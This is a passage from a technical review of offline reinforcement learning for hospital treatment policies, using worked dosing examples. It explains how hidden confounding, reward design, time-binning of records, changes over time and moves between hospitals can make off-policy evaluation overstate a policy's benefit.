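- **The effective sample size as a number of patients.** *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* cites a rule of thumb that it should be at least 10 per cent of the dataset, but 10 per cent of 200 patients is only 20. The count has to be large enough to detect the improvement the hospital cares about.
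- **The exclusions.** If the analyst dropped patients to improve overlap, the estimate applies only to the rest, and the hospital needs a separate rule for those it left out.
- **The range without extrapolation.** The analyst should recompute the value assuming the worst and then the best outcome for every unsupported decision. If current practice falls inside that range, the case for the candidate depends on the model's guesses about treatments that nobody received.

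## Whether the records reveal why decisions were made

The three views also disagree about how much it matters that doctors have reasons they never write down. The lower bounds that Thomas and colleagues use account for chance but not for bias from unrecorded reasons. A count threshold like the one in SPIBB has the same weakness, since having 5,000 records instead of 50 does not remove the bias. Many clinical researchers think such reasons are so common in medicine that only a randomised trial can show whether a policy helps.

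### A reason that nobody recorded

Suppose the doctors in the running example can see whether a patient is in distress, but the chart has no field for it. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are in distress. Whichever dose they get, 72 per cent of the distressed patients survive, compared with 92 per cent of the others. The doctors are wary of giving distressed patients the high dose, so they give it to only 20 of them and to 180 of the others.

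On average, 180 of the 200 high-dose patients survive, as do 640 of the 800 on the low dose. The records therefore show survival rates of 0.90 and 0.80, as before, and the estimate for the candidate is still 0.86. But the dose makes no difference to anyone here, so the candidate's true value is 0.82, the same as current practice. More data would only increase confidence in the wrong estimate. With a million patients, Hoeffding's lower bound would be 0.856, and the hospital would adopt a policy that does not improve survival. A doubly robust estimator would have the same bias.

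*Hidden confounding* occurs when an unrecorded factor influences both the decision and its outcome. The pattern in the old data then does not represent the causal effect of the action, as *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give reasons to expect it in hospitals. Clinicians act on what they see and on conversations with patients, and little of this reaches the chart in a usable form. Emergency patients often have no earlier records at the hospital, so their other illnesses may go unrecorded. Even automated systems at technology companies sometimes use information that nobody logs.

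### How strong the hidden reason would have to be

The records can't show whether hidden confounding exists, but an analyst can calculate how much damage it could do at a given strength. This is *sensitivity analysis*. A common version, the *marginal sensitivity model*, limits how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the high dose, given the chart and the hidden factor) / (odds of the high dose, given the chart alone) ≤ Γ

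If Γ = 1, the hidden factor has no influence on treatment. In the running example, the probability of the high dose is 20 per cent, so the odds are 0.25. If Γ = 2, knowing the hidden factor could change the odds to anything from 0.125 to 0.5, which means a probability between 11 and 33 per cent.

Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, derive a simple way to find the worst case. The hospital knows how the high-dose patients fared on the high dose. It doesn't know how the other 80 per cent would have fared on it, but the limit on the odds implies that their death rate would have been at most Γ times as high. With Γ = 2, it could be 0.20 instead of 0.10. In the same way, the death rate on the low dose could be 0.40 instead of 0.20 among the patients who didn't get it. The worst-case survival rates if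 everyone got the same dose are therefore:

- high dose: 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.82
- low dose: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.76

The candidate's worst-case value is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.796, which is below the baseline of 0.82 even with unlimited data. Its best-case value is 0.892, so it may still be an improvement, but the records can't rule out harm.

The candidate could do harm because it discards what the doctors know. In the worst case, giving the high dose to a random 20 per cent of patients would result in a survival rate of 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.772. The doctors give the high dose to the same share of patients and achieve 0.82, because they can tell who needs which dose from information that isn't in the chart.

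Changing the weights gives the same result. A high-dose patient has an inverse-probability weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and Γ = 2 allows anything from 3 to 9. In the worst case, the patients who died get a weight of 9. The survivors can't all get the minimum of 3, because the high-dose patients represent the whole population and their weights must add up to the total number of patients. The survivors' average weight is therefore 4.56, which gives 0.82 again. An analyst who used 3 and divided by the sum of the weights would get 0.75 for each dose and for the candidate. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) shows that an influential earlier method was too cautious because it ignored constraints of this kind. It also proves that the worst cases for both treatments can occur together, so 0.796 is the tightest possible bound.

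Someone has to choose Γ, because the data don't determine it. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the doctors who made the decisions. A hospital could also leave out a variable it did record, such as kidney function, and see how far the odds shift, though the unrecorded factor may have a stronger effect. Another approach is to report the *design sensitivity*, the value of Γ at which the conclusion fails. In the running example this is 1.625. At that value, a hidden factor could move the probability of the high dose from 20 per cent to as little as 13 or as much as 29, and the candidate might be no better than current practice. Such a shift seems quite plausible for something a doctor can see at the bedside.

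Distress in the earlier example has a much stronger influence on treatment. It cuts the odds of the high dose to a sixth of their usual value, so Γ would have to be 6. Yet it lowers the candidate's true value only to 0.82, the same as the worst case at Γ = 1.625. This is because Γ limits only the link between the hidden factor and treatment. The worst case assumes that the factor predicts survival about as well as that limit allows, whereas distress is a fairly weak predictor. Dorn and Guo find that hidden factors can distort estimates less when the recorded variables predict the outcome well. Recording more about each patient therefore helps even if some reasons for treatment stay hidden.

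These figures don't account for chance, so a real hospital would need to add a margin for it. Dorn and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the bounds. These intervals can remain valid, though wider than necessary, when some of the fitted models are wrong.

### Confounding over several decisions

A slight bias in each decision can become overwhelming over a whole hospital stay. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example, adapted here to medicine. Half the patients are hardy and will survive, and half are frail and will die, whatever dose they get. The chart doesn't show which patients are frail. Each day, a hardy patient has a 59 per cent chance of getting the high dose and a frail one has a 41 per cent chance, so the odds of getting it are about twice as high for the hardy patient.

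After one day, importance sampling estimates a survival rate of 59 per cent for always giving the high dose, when the true rate is 50 per cent. After ten days, a hardy patient is 32 times as likely as a frail one to have received the high dose every day, so the estimate rises to 32/33, or 97 per cent, and collecting more data will not correct it.

Worst-case bounds widen just as quickly. In the ten-decision version of the running example, a patient who always gets the high dose has a weight of 59,049. If the marginal model with Γ = 2 applies separately to each decision, the correct weight could be anywhere from 357 to 21 million. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, call such bounds "exponentially conservative". Useful bounds over many decisions therefore need a further assumption about the hidden factor.

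Namkoong and colleagues assume that it affects only one decision, at a known time. Their example is whether to start antibiotics when a patient with possible sepsis arrives. Undiagnosed heart failure may delay the diagnosis, but the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulator, they compared a policy that gives antibiotics immediately with one that doesn't. They generated data with Γ = 5, and their bounds showed that immediate antibiotics were better at any Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which just divides every positive return by Γ, could show this only up to 1.75. (Their Γ compares two patients with identical charts, while the marginal model compares each patient with the average for that chart. A marginal limit of 2 lets two patients' odds differ by a factor of 4, so the 5.6 is not on the same scale as the 1.625 above.)

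Kallus and Zhou allow the hidden factor to affect every decision, but assume that earlier treatment doesn't influence it. This covers a fixed trait, such as a patient's income or attitude to risk, and a factor that arises anew at each decision. Distress would violate the assumption if yesterday's dose could relieve it, and a patient's unrecorded condition often responds to treatment. Under this assumption, Kallus and Zhou can use occupancy ratios to find the lowest and highest values a policy could have, given the records and the chosen Γ. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) uses a similar assumption to learn policies as well as evaluate them. Kallus and Zhou recommend using their analysis to decide whether to collect more data or run a trial, not as a substitute for either.

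### Proxies and instruments

Extra information can sometimes replace a guess about Γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists proxies and instruments among the options when the records lack the variables needed to adjust for confounding.

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that reflects a hidden one, as the number of times a patient pressed the call button might reflect distress. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested proxies in a simulated dosing task where the best dose depends on the patient's hidden sensitivity to the drug. A policy that used a proxy for sensitivity kept a high reward as confounding grew stronger, while a standard policy got worse. However, the simulation supplied a suitable proxy. Kallus and Zhou point out that such methods generally need the proxies to reflect every hidden confounder, which a hospital can't check for a factor it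 never measured.

An *instrument* influences which treatment people get but does not otherwise affect their outcome. If some hospitals prescribe a drug more readily than others, and patients are assigned to hospitals more or less by chance, comparing the hospitals could reveal the drug's effect. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* tried this with anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots, in 6,458 stroke patients with an irregular heartbeat. Hospital prescribing rates strongly predicted treatment, but they were also related to 10 of the 28 patient characteristics tested. The study rejected its estimate because hospitals that prescribed more anticoagulants evidently differed in other ways too.

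### A variable in the logs but not at deployment

Sometimes the records do contain the doctors' reasons, but the new policy can't use them. The law may forbid a decision tool to consider a patient's social circumstances, or a test may be too expensive to run on everyone. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for this situation. A *runtime confounder* is a variable in the logs that influenced both the old decisions and their outcomes but is unavailable when the new policy runs.

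An obvious but wrong solution is to delete the variable from the old data, so that the records match what the policy will see. This turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one. Kim and colleagues instead keep it in the denominator of the importance weight:

weight = π(action | what the policy will see) / πb(action | everything the doctors used)

In the distress example, suppose the hospital had recorded distress but the candidate can't use it. A calm patient on the high dose gets a weight of 0.6/0.36 = 1.67, and a distressed one gets 0.6/0.04 = 15. With low-dose weights of 0.625 for calm patients and 0.417 for distressed ones, the estimate averages 0.82, the correct value. Deleting distress from the records would give 0.86 again. Including distress in the weights makes the estimate noisier, because the largest weight rises from 3 to 15.

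Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations with 8,000 trajectories of five decisions each. As the withheld variables became more important, deleting them led to worse policies and to confidence intervals that usually missed the true value. Their own method came close to a policy that could use every variable.

Correct weights remove the bias, but a policy without the variable may still make worse decisions than one with it. The method estimates this loss by learning one policy with the variable and one without it on part of the data, then comparing their values on the rest. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, Kim and colleagues withheld a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers. Deleting these variables from the logs did little harm. Having the subtype at deployment improved the policy's value by about 6 points, while the other five variables made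 almost no difference. But even when the subtype was free to collect, the procedure recommended collecting it in only 59 per cent of runs, so a recommendation against collecting a variable is weak evidence that it is useless. The approach also assumes that the logs contain every important reason for the doctors' decisions.

### Prognosis inside the reward

Kihun Rhee's stroke registry study, published in August 2026, found a gain that disappeared when the reward no longer reflected how ill patients were on arrival. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals after guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward was based mainly on disability three months after the stroke, rated on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms)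 to 6 (death).

Rhee tried five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, though not every combination. In a first comparison with a common reward, none of the five families showed improvement over the doctors. The gains that looked significant came later, from conservative Q-learning with particular rewards. Rhee evaluated these policies by fitted Q-evaluation. The learner's own Q-values would have been far less reliable, because they exaggerated the gains by a factor of 5 to 131 across about 450 training runs.

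Rhee then removed baseline prognosis from the reward. A separate model predicted each patient's disability from 743 features that excluded treatment, and it explained 70 per cent of the variation. The corrected reward measured how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. The second row of the table adds a penalty for early deterioration, and the corrected version also removes the predicted risk of deterioration. The last row covers the 35,744 patients with a one-year follow-up.

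| Outcome in the reward | Estimated gain | Gain after removing prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 (p = 0.048) | +0.0033 (p = 0.132) |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) | +0.0025 (p = 0.291) |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 (p = 0.001) | −0.0004 (p = 0.843) |

Even the uncorrected gains were tiny. The study treats one point on the disability scale, which corresponds to 0.167, as the smallest difference that matters to patients, and a gain of 0.0101 is about 6 per cent of that. In a simpler analysis without reinforcement learning, the apparent benefit of statins also shrank after the correction. It fell by 75 per cent, and by 90 per cent among patients who had a realistic chance of either treatment.

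Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. The disability score reflects both the severity of the stroke and how well treatment worked, and severity also influences which drugs doctors choose. An evaluation that doesn't fully separate severity from the effect of treatment can credit a policy with the good outcomes of patients who were never very ill. In the distress example, the hospital could correct for this by scoring each patient by survival minus expected survival (0.92 or 0.72). Both doses would then average zero, and the candidate's apparent gain of 0.04 would disappear.

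The correction subtracts a number that depends only on a patient's condition at arrival, so with exact learning and evaluation it should lower every policy's value by the same amount and leave the difference between two policies unchanged. The fall from 0.0133 to −0.0004 therefore suggests errors in fitting, or information that the prognosis model had and the evaluation lacked. The second explanation is plausible because the policy's state contained only 421 features. Any other feature in the registry that influenced treatment would have acted as a hidden confounder, even though it was recorded. The three-month comparison is harder to interpret because the corrected reward also dropped a separate penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery.

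One result is easier to explain if the evaluation is unstable than if the corrections simply removed bias. When Rhee corrected the final disability score but not the penalty for early deterioration, the estimated gain of 0.0101 became a loss of 0.0065, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting the penalty as well raised the estimate to a gain of 0.0025.

### Why the E-value check missed it

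The study also calculated an *E-value*, a common check for hidden confounding. This is the smallest risk ratio that an unrecorded factor would need to have with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The E-value for the gain of 0.0101 was 18.37, which would normally be very reassuring because few unrecorded factors have associations that strong. But the check didn't cover stroke severity, which was in the records and distorted the estimate through the reward.

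Rhee also calculated the E-value in an unusual way. E-values are calculated from a risk ratio, but the gain was a difference in policy value, so Rhee divided it by its standard error and used the exponential of the result as the risk ratio. The E-value therefore depends on the precision of the estimate as well as the size of the effect. The same gain of 0.0101 has an E-value of 18.37 if the three random seeds are treated as independent, and 302 if all 15 evaluations are. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion probably exaggerates the E-value. Even without reward-embedded confounding, an E-value of 18.37 would be poor evidence that the gain was real.

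### Limits of the stroke study

The study has a single author and uses one registry, from large hospitals that follow guidelines closely and may have little room for improvement. The problem was also nearly static, with 98.3 per cent of the features staying almost the same between the two decisions. Of the seven that changed, six only recorded the drugs given, and the seventh was missing for about 80 per cent of patients. The results therefore provide little evidence about treatments that doctors adjust every few hours.

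The correction may also have removed some real benefit. If doctors tend to give a helpful drug to a certain kind of patient, a model that predicts outcomes from patient characteristics will attribute part of the drug's effect to those characteristics. Rhee estimates that at most 27 per cent of the effect was misattributed in this way, and adjusting for it raises the corrected three-month gain only from 0.0033 to 0.0045. That estimate is based on statins alone and assumes that they help everyone equally. The loss could be larger if the prognosis model used information from after treatment. The study calls its 743 features "baseline", but they include a classification of the stroke that doctors finalise only at discharge. The study also describes removing discharge scores and length of stay from the same original list to produce the 421 features, but does not say that the prognosis model excluded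 them.

Despite these limits, other studies can easily use the correction as a test. A hospital can predict each patient's prognosis using only information from before treatment, subtract it from the reward, and repeat the evaluation. If the estimated gain changes a lot, something is wrong with the evaluation, whatever the cause. Rhee reviewed three highly cited clinical papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, and none had run this test.

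## Whether prepared data match the setting of use

Before learning a policy from hospital records, researchers usually divide each patient's stay into equal time windows and summarise each window in one row. The third disagreement is about whether these rows describe the process in which the policy will be used. A row can misrepresent what a doctor knew and then did, and neither the lower bounds of Thomas and colleagues nor SPIBB's counts can reveal this. Those who call for prospective trials can argue that only live use exposes the policy to the real process.

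Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their records into regular intervals, and only one explicitly modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

### A four-hour timeline

Suppose a patient with sepsis has the following blood pressure readings. They are mean arterial pressures, which doctors usually try to keep above 65.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | Pressure is steady, averaging 72 |
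| 08:00 | Pressure is 70 |
| 09:00 | Pressure falls to 55 |
| 09:15 | The doctor starts a vasopressor |
| 10:00 | Pressure is 70 |
| 11:00 | Pressure is 75 |
| 12:00 | The window closes |

The average for the window from 08:00 to 12:00 is 67.5. If an analyst puts this average in the same row as the treatment, the row shows a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with a pressure of 67.5, when the doctor saw 55. Nobody could have known the average until noon, and by then the drug had raised it. This mistake, called *temporal misalignment*, breaks the assumption that the state contains only what the decision-maker knew before acting. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects of this error on sepsis research.

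The error can make a harmful policy look good. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients begin a window with low pressure. Doctors give half of them a drug that restores normal pressure within the window, and 80 per cent of the treated patients survive, against 60 per cent of the untreated. The other 500 have normal pressure and get no drug, and 95 per cent survive. If the rows use each patient's pressure at the end of the window, they look like this:

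| Pressure in the row | Drug | Patients | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Yes | 250 | 80% |
| Normal | No | 500 | 95% |
| Low | No | 250 | 60% |

The drug now seems to reduce survival by 15 points, and patients with low pressure never seem to get it. A learner would conclude that doctors should stop using it. In these rows, doctors withhold the drug from two-thirds of patients with normal pressure, so those untreated patients get a weight of 1.5. Importance sampling then gives the no-drug policy an estimated survival rate of

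(500 × 1.5 × 0.95 + 250 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 0.8625

The policy's true survival rate is 0.775, below the 0.825 achieved by current practice, even though the policy looks like an improvement. The effective sample size is 727, which would not raise concern.

Shifting the rows by one step corrects this by pairing each window's summary with the treatment in the next window. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) defines the state s_k as a summary of everything up to the end of window k, and the action a_k as the treatment during window k + 1. In the diuretic study, Lee and colleagues also paired each day's treatment with the previous day's state. They ended their windows at 6 AM because most ward rounds, where doctors make these decisions, take place just afterwards.

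### What the shift leaves wrong

In the timeline, the shift pairs the 09:15 vasopressor with the average pressure of 72 from the previous window. The rows then show a doctor treating a stable patient whose pressure drops afterward, so the drop that prompted the treatment looks like its result. This happens whenever a doctor responds to an event within the same window.

Frost and colleagues measured how common the problem is among 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV, a hospital database. They found 39,342 cases where a high glucose reading preceded an increase in insulin and 2,049 where a low reading preceded a cut. After they grouped the data into time bins and applied the one-step shift, more than 70 per cent of these pairs appeared in the wrong causal order, and the proportion rose with wider bins.

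Doctors acted quickly, with a median delay of 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. If bin boundaries fall at random, two events 14 minutes apart have a 77 per cent chance of sharing a one-hour bin and a 94 per cent chance of sharing a four-hour one. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

### A trial on virtual patients

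Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator, as Thomas and colleagues did for their insulin example, to test whether these distortions lead to worse treatment. The trial had 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: 18 for training, six for validation and six for the final test.

1. A policy trained by trial and error in the simulator played the part of a competent but imperfect doctor. It could change the insulin infusion only at random intervals of between ten minutes and two hours.
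2. The researchers recorded 10 million steps of its decisions. They kept one copy unprocessed and made three others. One treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, and the other two averaged the data into two-hour and four-hour bins.
3. They trained three algorithms on each copy, 50 times each. Behavioural cloning simply imitates the recorded decisions. The others were conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, which also keeps the policy close to recorded actions.
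4. They ran every resulting policy on the six test patients.

With unprocessed data, both Q-learning methods clearly beat the simulated doctor. Their performance fell as the data became coarser. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60 per cent worse than policies trained on unprocessed data. Of the policies trained on resampled data, only implicit Q-learning on the ten-minute data beat the simulated doctor, and only modestly.

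The ten-minute copy involves no averaging, so its failure must have another cause. It splits a two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, so policies are trained as if a dose could be corrected ten minutes later. In use, the next chance to correct it may be two hours away. These policies also performed disappointingly when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that more decisions gave them more chances to drift into situations the records didn't cover.

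Fitted Q-evaluation was fairly accurate on the unprocessed and ten-minute data. On the binned data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than those the policies achieved. A hospital with only the binned records would have predicted a large improvement from policies that at best matched current practice.

The size of the effect may not carry over to real wards. The simulated doctor's timing was random, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The simulator also records only a few measurements, so averaging them may lose more than it would in a full chart. The policy trained on four-hour bins could not act every four hours in either test setting, so part of its loss may come from the change of schedule rather than from rows in the wrong causal order. This matters for a treatment like the diuretics, where a daily decision at a fixed time is close to what the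 ward already does.

### Why held-out patients don't reveal the error

Researchers usually guard against over-optimism by testing a policy on patients they left out of training. This exposes a policy that did well on the training patients by luck, but it misses errors in data preparation, because they affect the held-out patients too. In the misaligned example, another 1,000 patients prepared in the same way would again give an estimate of about 0.8625, and a million would only make it more precise. Frost and colleagues applied their evaluation to the starting states of virtual patients that the learner had never seen, and the estimates were still far too optimistic.

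Switching to a doubly robust estimator or a stricter bound wouldn't help either, because both would use the same rows. Records from another hospital also wouldn't help if the same code prepared them.

To check for this problem, an analyst can use the original timestamps to rebuild what the chart contained at the minute of each decision in a sample, then compare it with the state in that decision's row. With little extra work, the analyst can also repeat the evaluation with the rows shifted by one step, or with narrower bins. If the estimate changes a lot, the hospital shouldn't rely on any version yet, because the analyst doesn't know which one is right.

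### Choosing a step size

Narrower windows are the obvious remedy. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, using the one-step shift throughout. They trained policies with *batch-constrained Q-learning*, which rules out actions that doctors rarely took, and evaluated each policy on test data at all four step sizes. For example, a four-hour policy repeats its action four times when evaluated on one-hour data.

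The table gives results for policies that used a fixed nearest-neighbour model of the doctors' behaviour. The estimates come from a form of weighted importance sampling. The corresponding figure for the doctors is 94.1 per cent. ESS is the effective sample size.

| Policy's step | Survival, one-hour data | ESS | Survival, eight-hour data | ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 48 | 94.1% | 341 |
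| 2 hours | 96.3% | 47 | 94.1% | 327 |
| 4 hours | 97.6% | 26 | 92.7% | 311 |
| 8 hours | 93.3% | 50 | 94.1% | 306 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the best and most stable overall, but the evidence is fairly weak. On one-hour data, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the one-hour policy (93.5 to 97.9) and the eight-hour policy (91.6 to 96.4) overlap. When the researchers trained the policies using a neural network to model the doctors' behaviour, the eight-hour policy had the highest estimate on one-hour data, though with an effective sample size of only 16.

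Finer time steps also reduce the effective sample size, because they mean more decisions per patient. The test set had roughly 2,750 stays, but the one-hour evaluations carried only about as much information as 50 or fewer. A hospital that narrows its time bins to reduce distortion may therefore get an estimate too noisy to use. Unlike Frost and colleagues, Sun and Tang couldn't run their policies to see which estimates were right.

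Another option is to drop fixed steps. A *semi-Markov decision process* allows the time between decisions to vary, and Frost and colleagues used one for their unprocessed data. The target for learning becomes

y = r + γ^Δt × (value at the next decision)

where r is the discounted reward collected in between and Δt is the number of time units until the next decision. If γ is 0.99 per ten minutes, the value two hours later counts for 0.99¹², or 0.89. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* presents a way to make this change to nearly any offline method that learns values. The difficulty with real charts is that they show when a doctor changed a dose, but often not when a doctor checked the patient and left it alone. The simulator labelled every decision.

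### What a coarse record has to keep

Data that merge different histories into one record can still be enough to evaluate a policy. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that for a single decision, the records determine a policy's value if, for each action, all the histories merged into a record have the same importance weight. Otherwise, the value can remain ambiguous however many records there are.

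Suppose the data record only a four-hour average of blood pressure, so patients whose pressure is falling look the same as an equal number whose pressure is rising. Doctors give half of each group the high dose and half the low dose. Across the two groups combined, 80 per cent of patients survive on each dose. A candidate policy would give the high dose to patients whose pressure is falling and the low dose to the rest. The correct weight for a high-dose patient is 2 if the pressure was falling and 0 if it was rising, but the record doesn't show which. Survival under the candidate policy could therefore be anything from 60 to 100 per cent.

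A candidate policy that sees only the average can't treat the two groups differently, but the problem remains if the doctors did, because the weights still vary within the record. Binning then hides a recorded reason for treatment, just as deleting distress from the chart would.

Lee, Zou and Kosorok use data from HeartSteps, a study that used phone messages to encourage walking, to show how quickly a needed distinction can disappear when data are grouped. A later version of HeartSteps used a threshold of 150 steps in the previous 40 minutes. The researchers took 6,590 moments with minute-by-minute step counts, grouped the counts into bins, and checked whether the bins still showed which side of the threshold a person was on.

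| Bin width | Moments the bins couldn't settle (median) |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.6% |
| 10 minutes | 13.4% |
| 15 minutes | 19.8% |
| 30 minutes | 48.9% |

Adding one number to the record, the total for the previous 40 minutes, settled every case. So keeping the few quantities that the policy and the doctors respond to can be better than recording everything in finer detail. In 24 video-recommendation tasks, researchers split each coarse record into up to 64 categories. Categories chosen to separate different weights narrowed the range of possible differences between policies by a median of 93 per cent. Random categories, or ones based on general user features, narrowed it by 26 to 30 per cent. But the analyst has to know which policies to compare before choosing the categories, and most hospital datasets exist long before anyone proposes a candidate policy.

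### When the process changes over time

The usual guarantee assumes that future patients come from the same process as past ones, which even perfectly prepared records cannot ensure. Suppose survival on the high dose in the running example fell steadily from 100 to 80 per cent over two years of records, while survival on the low dose stayed at 80 per cent. The two-year averages are 90 and 80 per cent, as before, so the candidate still seems to raise survival from 82 to 86 per cent. If the trend continues for another year, survival on the high dose will fall to 70 per cent. Survival under the candidate will then be 74 per cent, against 78 per cent under current practice.

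Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, try to keep the guarantee when the process changes. Limiting how fast the environment itself can change isn't enough. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a total change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities could move a policy's value by 9.9 from one trajectory to the next, on a scale from −100 to 100. They assume instead that every policy's value follows a smooth trend. Their algorithm, SPIN, splits the data as High Confidence Policy Improvement does, but judges each policy by a forecast:

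1. For each past trajectory, estimate how the candidate would have done at that time, using per-decision importance sampling.
2. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to a chosen future date. Do the same for the current policy, whose value may also be changing.
3. Measure the uncertainty with the *wild bootstrap*, which randomly flips the signs of the curve's errors to create many alternative histories and refits the curve to each.
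4. Switch only if the lower bound for the candidate is above the upper bound for the current policy.

The researchers tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each algorithm adopted a policy worse than the existing one; the target was 5 per cent. A higher speed means faster change.

| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
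|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecasts with no safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The ordinary safety test failed most often when change was slow. Fast change makes the returns vary so much that the test rarely reaches the confidence level needed to approve a policy. Under slow change, the data look orderly, so the test approves policies that are already going out of date. A hospital therefore can't dismiss the problem just because its practice changes gradually. When nothing changed, SPIN was overly conservative and gained less than the ordinary method (0.62 against 0.85).

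SPIN's guarantee is weaker than the exact bounds described earlier. Its intervals are only approximate when data are limited, and the guarantee covers one chosen future date, not the whole period up to it. It also requires that past decisions don't cause the change, so it doesn't apply to antibiotic resistance created by the hospital's own prescribing. Nor does it cover sudden breaks, such as a new treatment guideline. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues) addresses one kind of break, in which abrupt shifts in the measurements make a policy misjudge the true state. This could happen when a laboratory replaces an analyser with one that gives higher readings.

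A simpler precaution is to test on the most recent data. Lee and colleagues trained their diuretic policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on those from 2019. They also compared the 2019 death rate estimated by their model of the doctors' policy with the actual rate, and both were 6.2 per cent. A large difference could have meant that the doctors had changed their practice. The match is reassuring about 2019, but changes with opposite effects on the death rate could cancel out, and the check doesn't cover later years.

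### When the policy moves to another site

The guarantee can fail at another hospital even if nothing changes over time. One reason is that the baseline is different. If doctors at a second hospital already give the high dose to 80 per cent of patients, the survival rate there is 88 per cent. The candidate would reduce it to 86 per cent, although it improved survival at the first hospital.

The patients may differ too. Suppose the high dose raises survival from 80 to 95 per cent in three-quarters of the first hospital's patients and lowers it from 80 to 75 per cent in the rest, so that average survival on the high dose is still 90 per cent. In an emergency department where only a tenth of patients benefit from the high dose, average survival on it would be 77 per cent. Overall survival there would be 78.2 per cent under the candidate, compared with 79.4 per cent if doctors give the high dose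 to one patient in five.

If the records show each patient's kind, an analyst can correct for this by multiplying the weights by the ratio of the two sites' shares of that kind, here 0.13 and 3.6. The correction doesn't work if similar patients respond differently at the new site, perhaps because nurses there check blood pressure less often. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, warns that evaluations of reinforcement learning may not generalise across settings or as practice changes.

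Data preparation can also make a policy unusable in emergency care. A policy trained on shifted four-hour windows needs a summary of the previous four hours, and a patient who has just arrived doesn't have one. For the same reason, the shifted training data contain no state for treatments in the first window, so the policy learns nothing directly about the earliest decisions. Sun and Tang excluded stays shorter than eight hours because they were too short for at least one of their step sizes.

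### What monitoring can catch

A hospital can monitor a policy's inputs from the first day, without waiting for outcomes. It can see whether a type of patient has gone from 2 per cent of the records to 15 per cent of new arrivals, or whether a measurement is suddenly missing or higher than before. But monitoring inputs won't show a change in how patients respond to treatment.

A hospital can detect a mismatch from outcomes, but only after patients have been exposed to the policy. In the misaligned example, the hospital expects 86.25 per cent of patients to survive under the no-drug policy, but only 77.5 per cent do. A single one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the shortfall after about 110 patients. On average, five or six more of those patients would have died than under current practice. Detecting a fall from 86 to 84 per cent would take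 about 1,900 patients, so a slow decline could go undetected for a long time.

Survival can also fall for reasons unrelated to the policy. In the diuretic study, the death rate rose from 5.2 per cent in 2015–2018 to 6.2 per cent in 2019, when no new policy was in use. A hospital that had introduced one at the start of 2019 might have blamed it for the increase. The most reliable safeguard is to keep treating a small, randomly chosen share of patients under the old policy. This provides a fair comparison as conditions change, although a smaller share means it takes longer to detect a difference.

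## Whether the evidence survives tuning and selection

Researchers usually try several algorithms, rewards and ways of grouping patients, then report the version that scored best. The fourth disagreement is about whether an estimate or a bound is still valid after such a search. Thomas and colleagues think it can be, if the final test uses data that played no part in the search. Laroche and colleagues treat SPIBB's threshold as a setting to tune, and their method has no final test to catch a bad choice. Those who call for prospective trials would test the policy on new patients, whose data could not have been used to tune it.

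### How a search produces false improvements

Suppose a hospital tests 20 policies that all have a value of exactly 0.82, the same as current practice. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding an improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false approval is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

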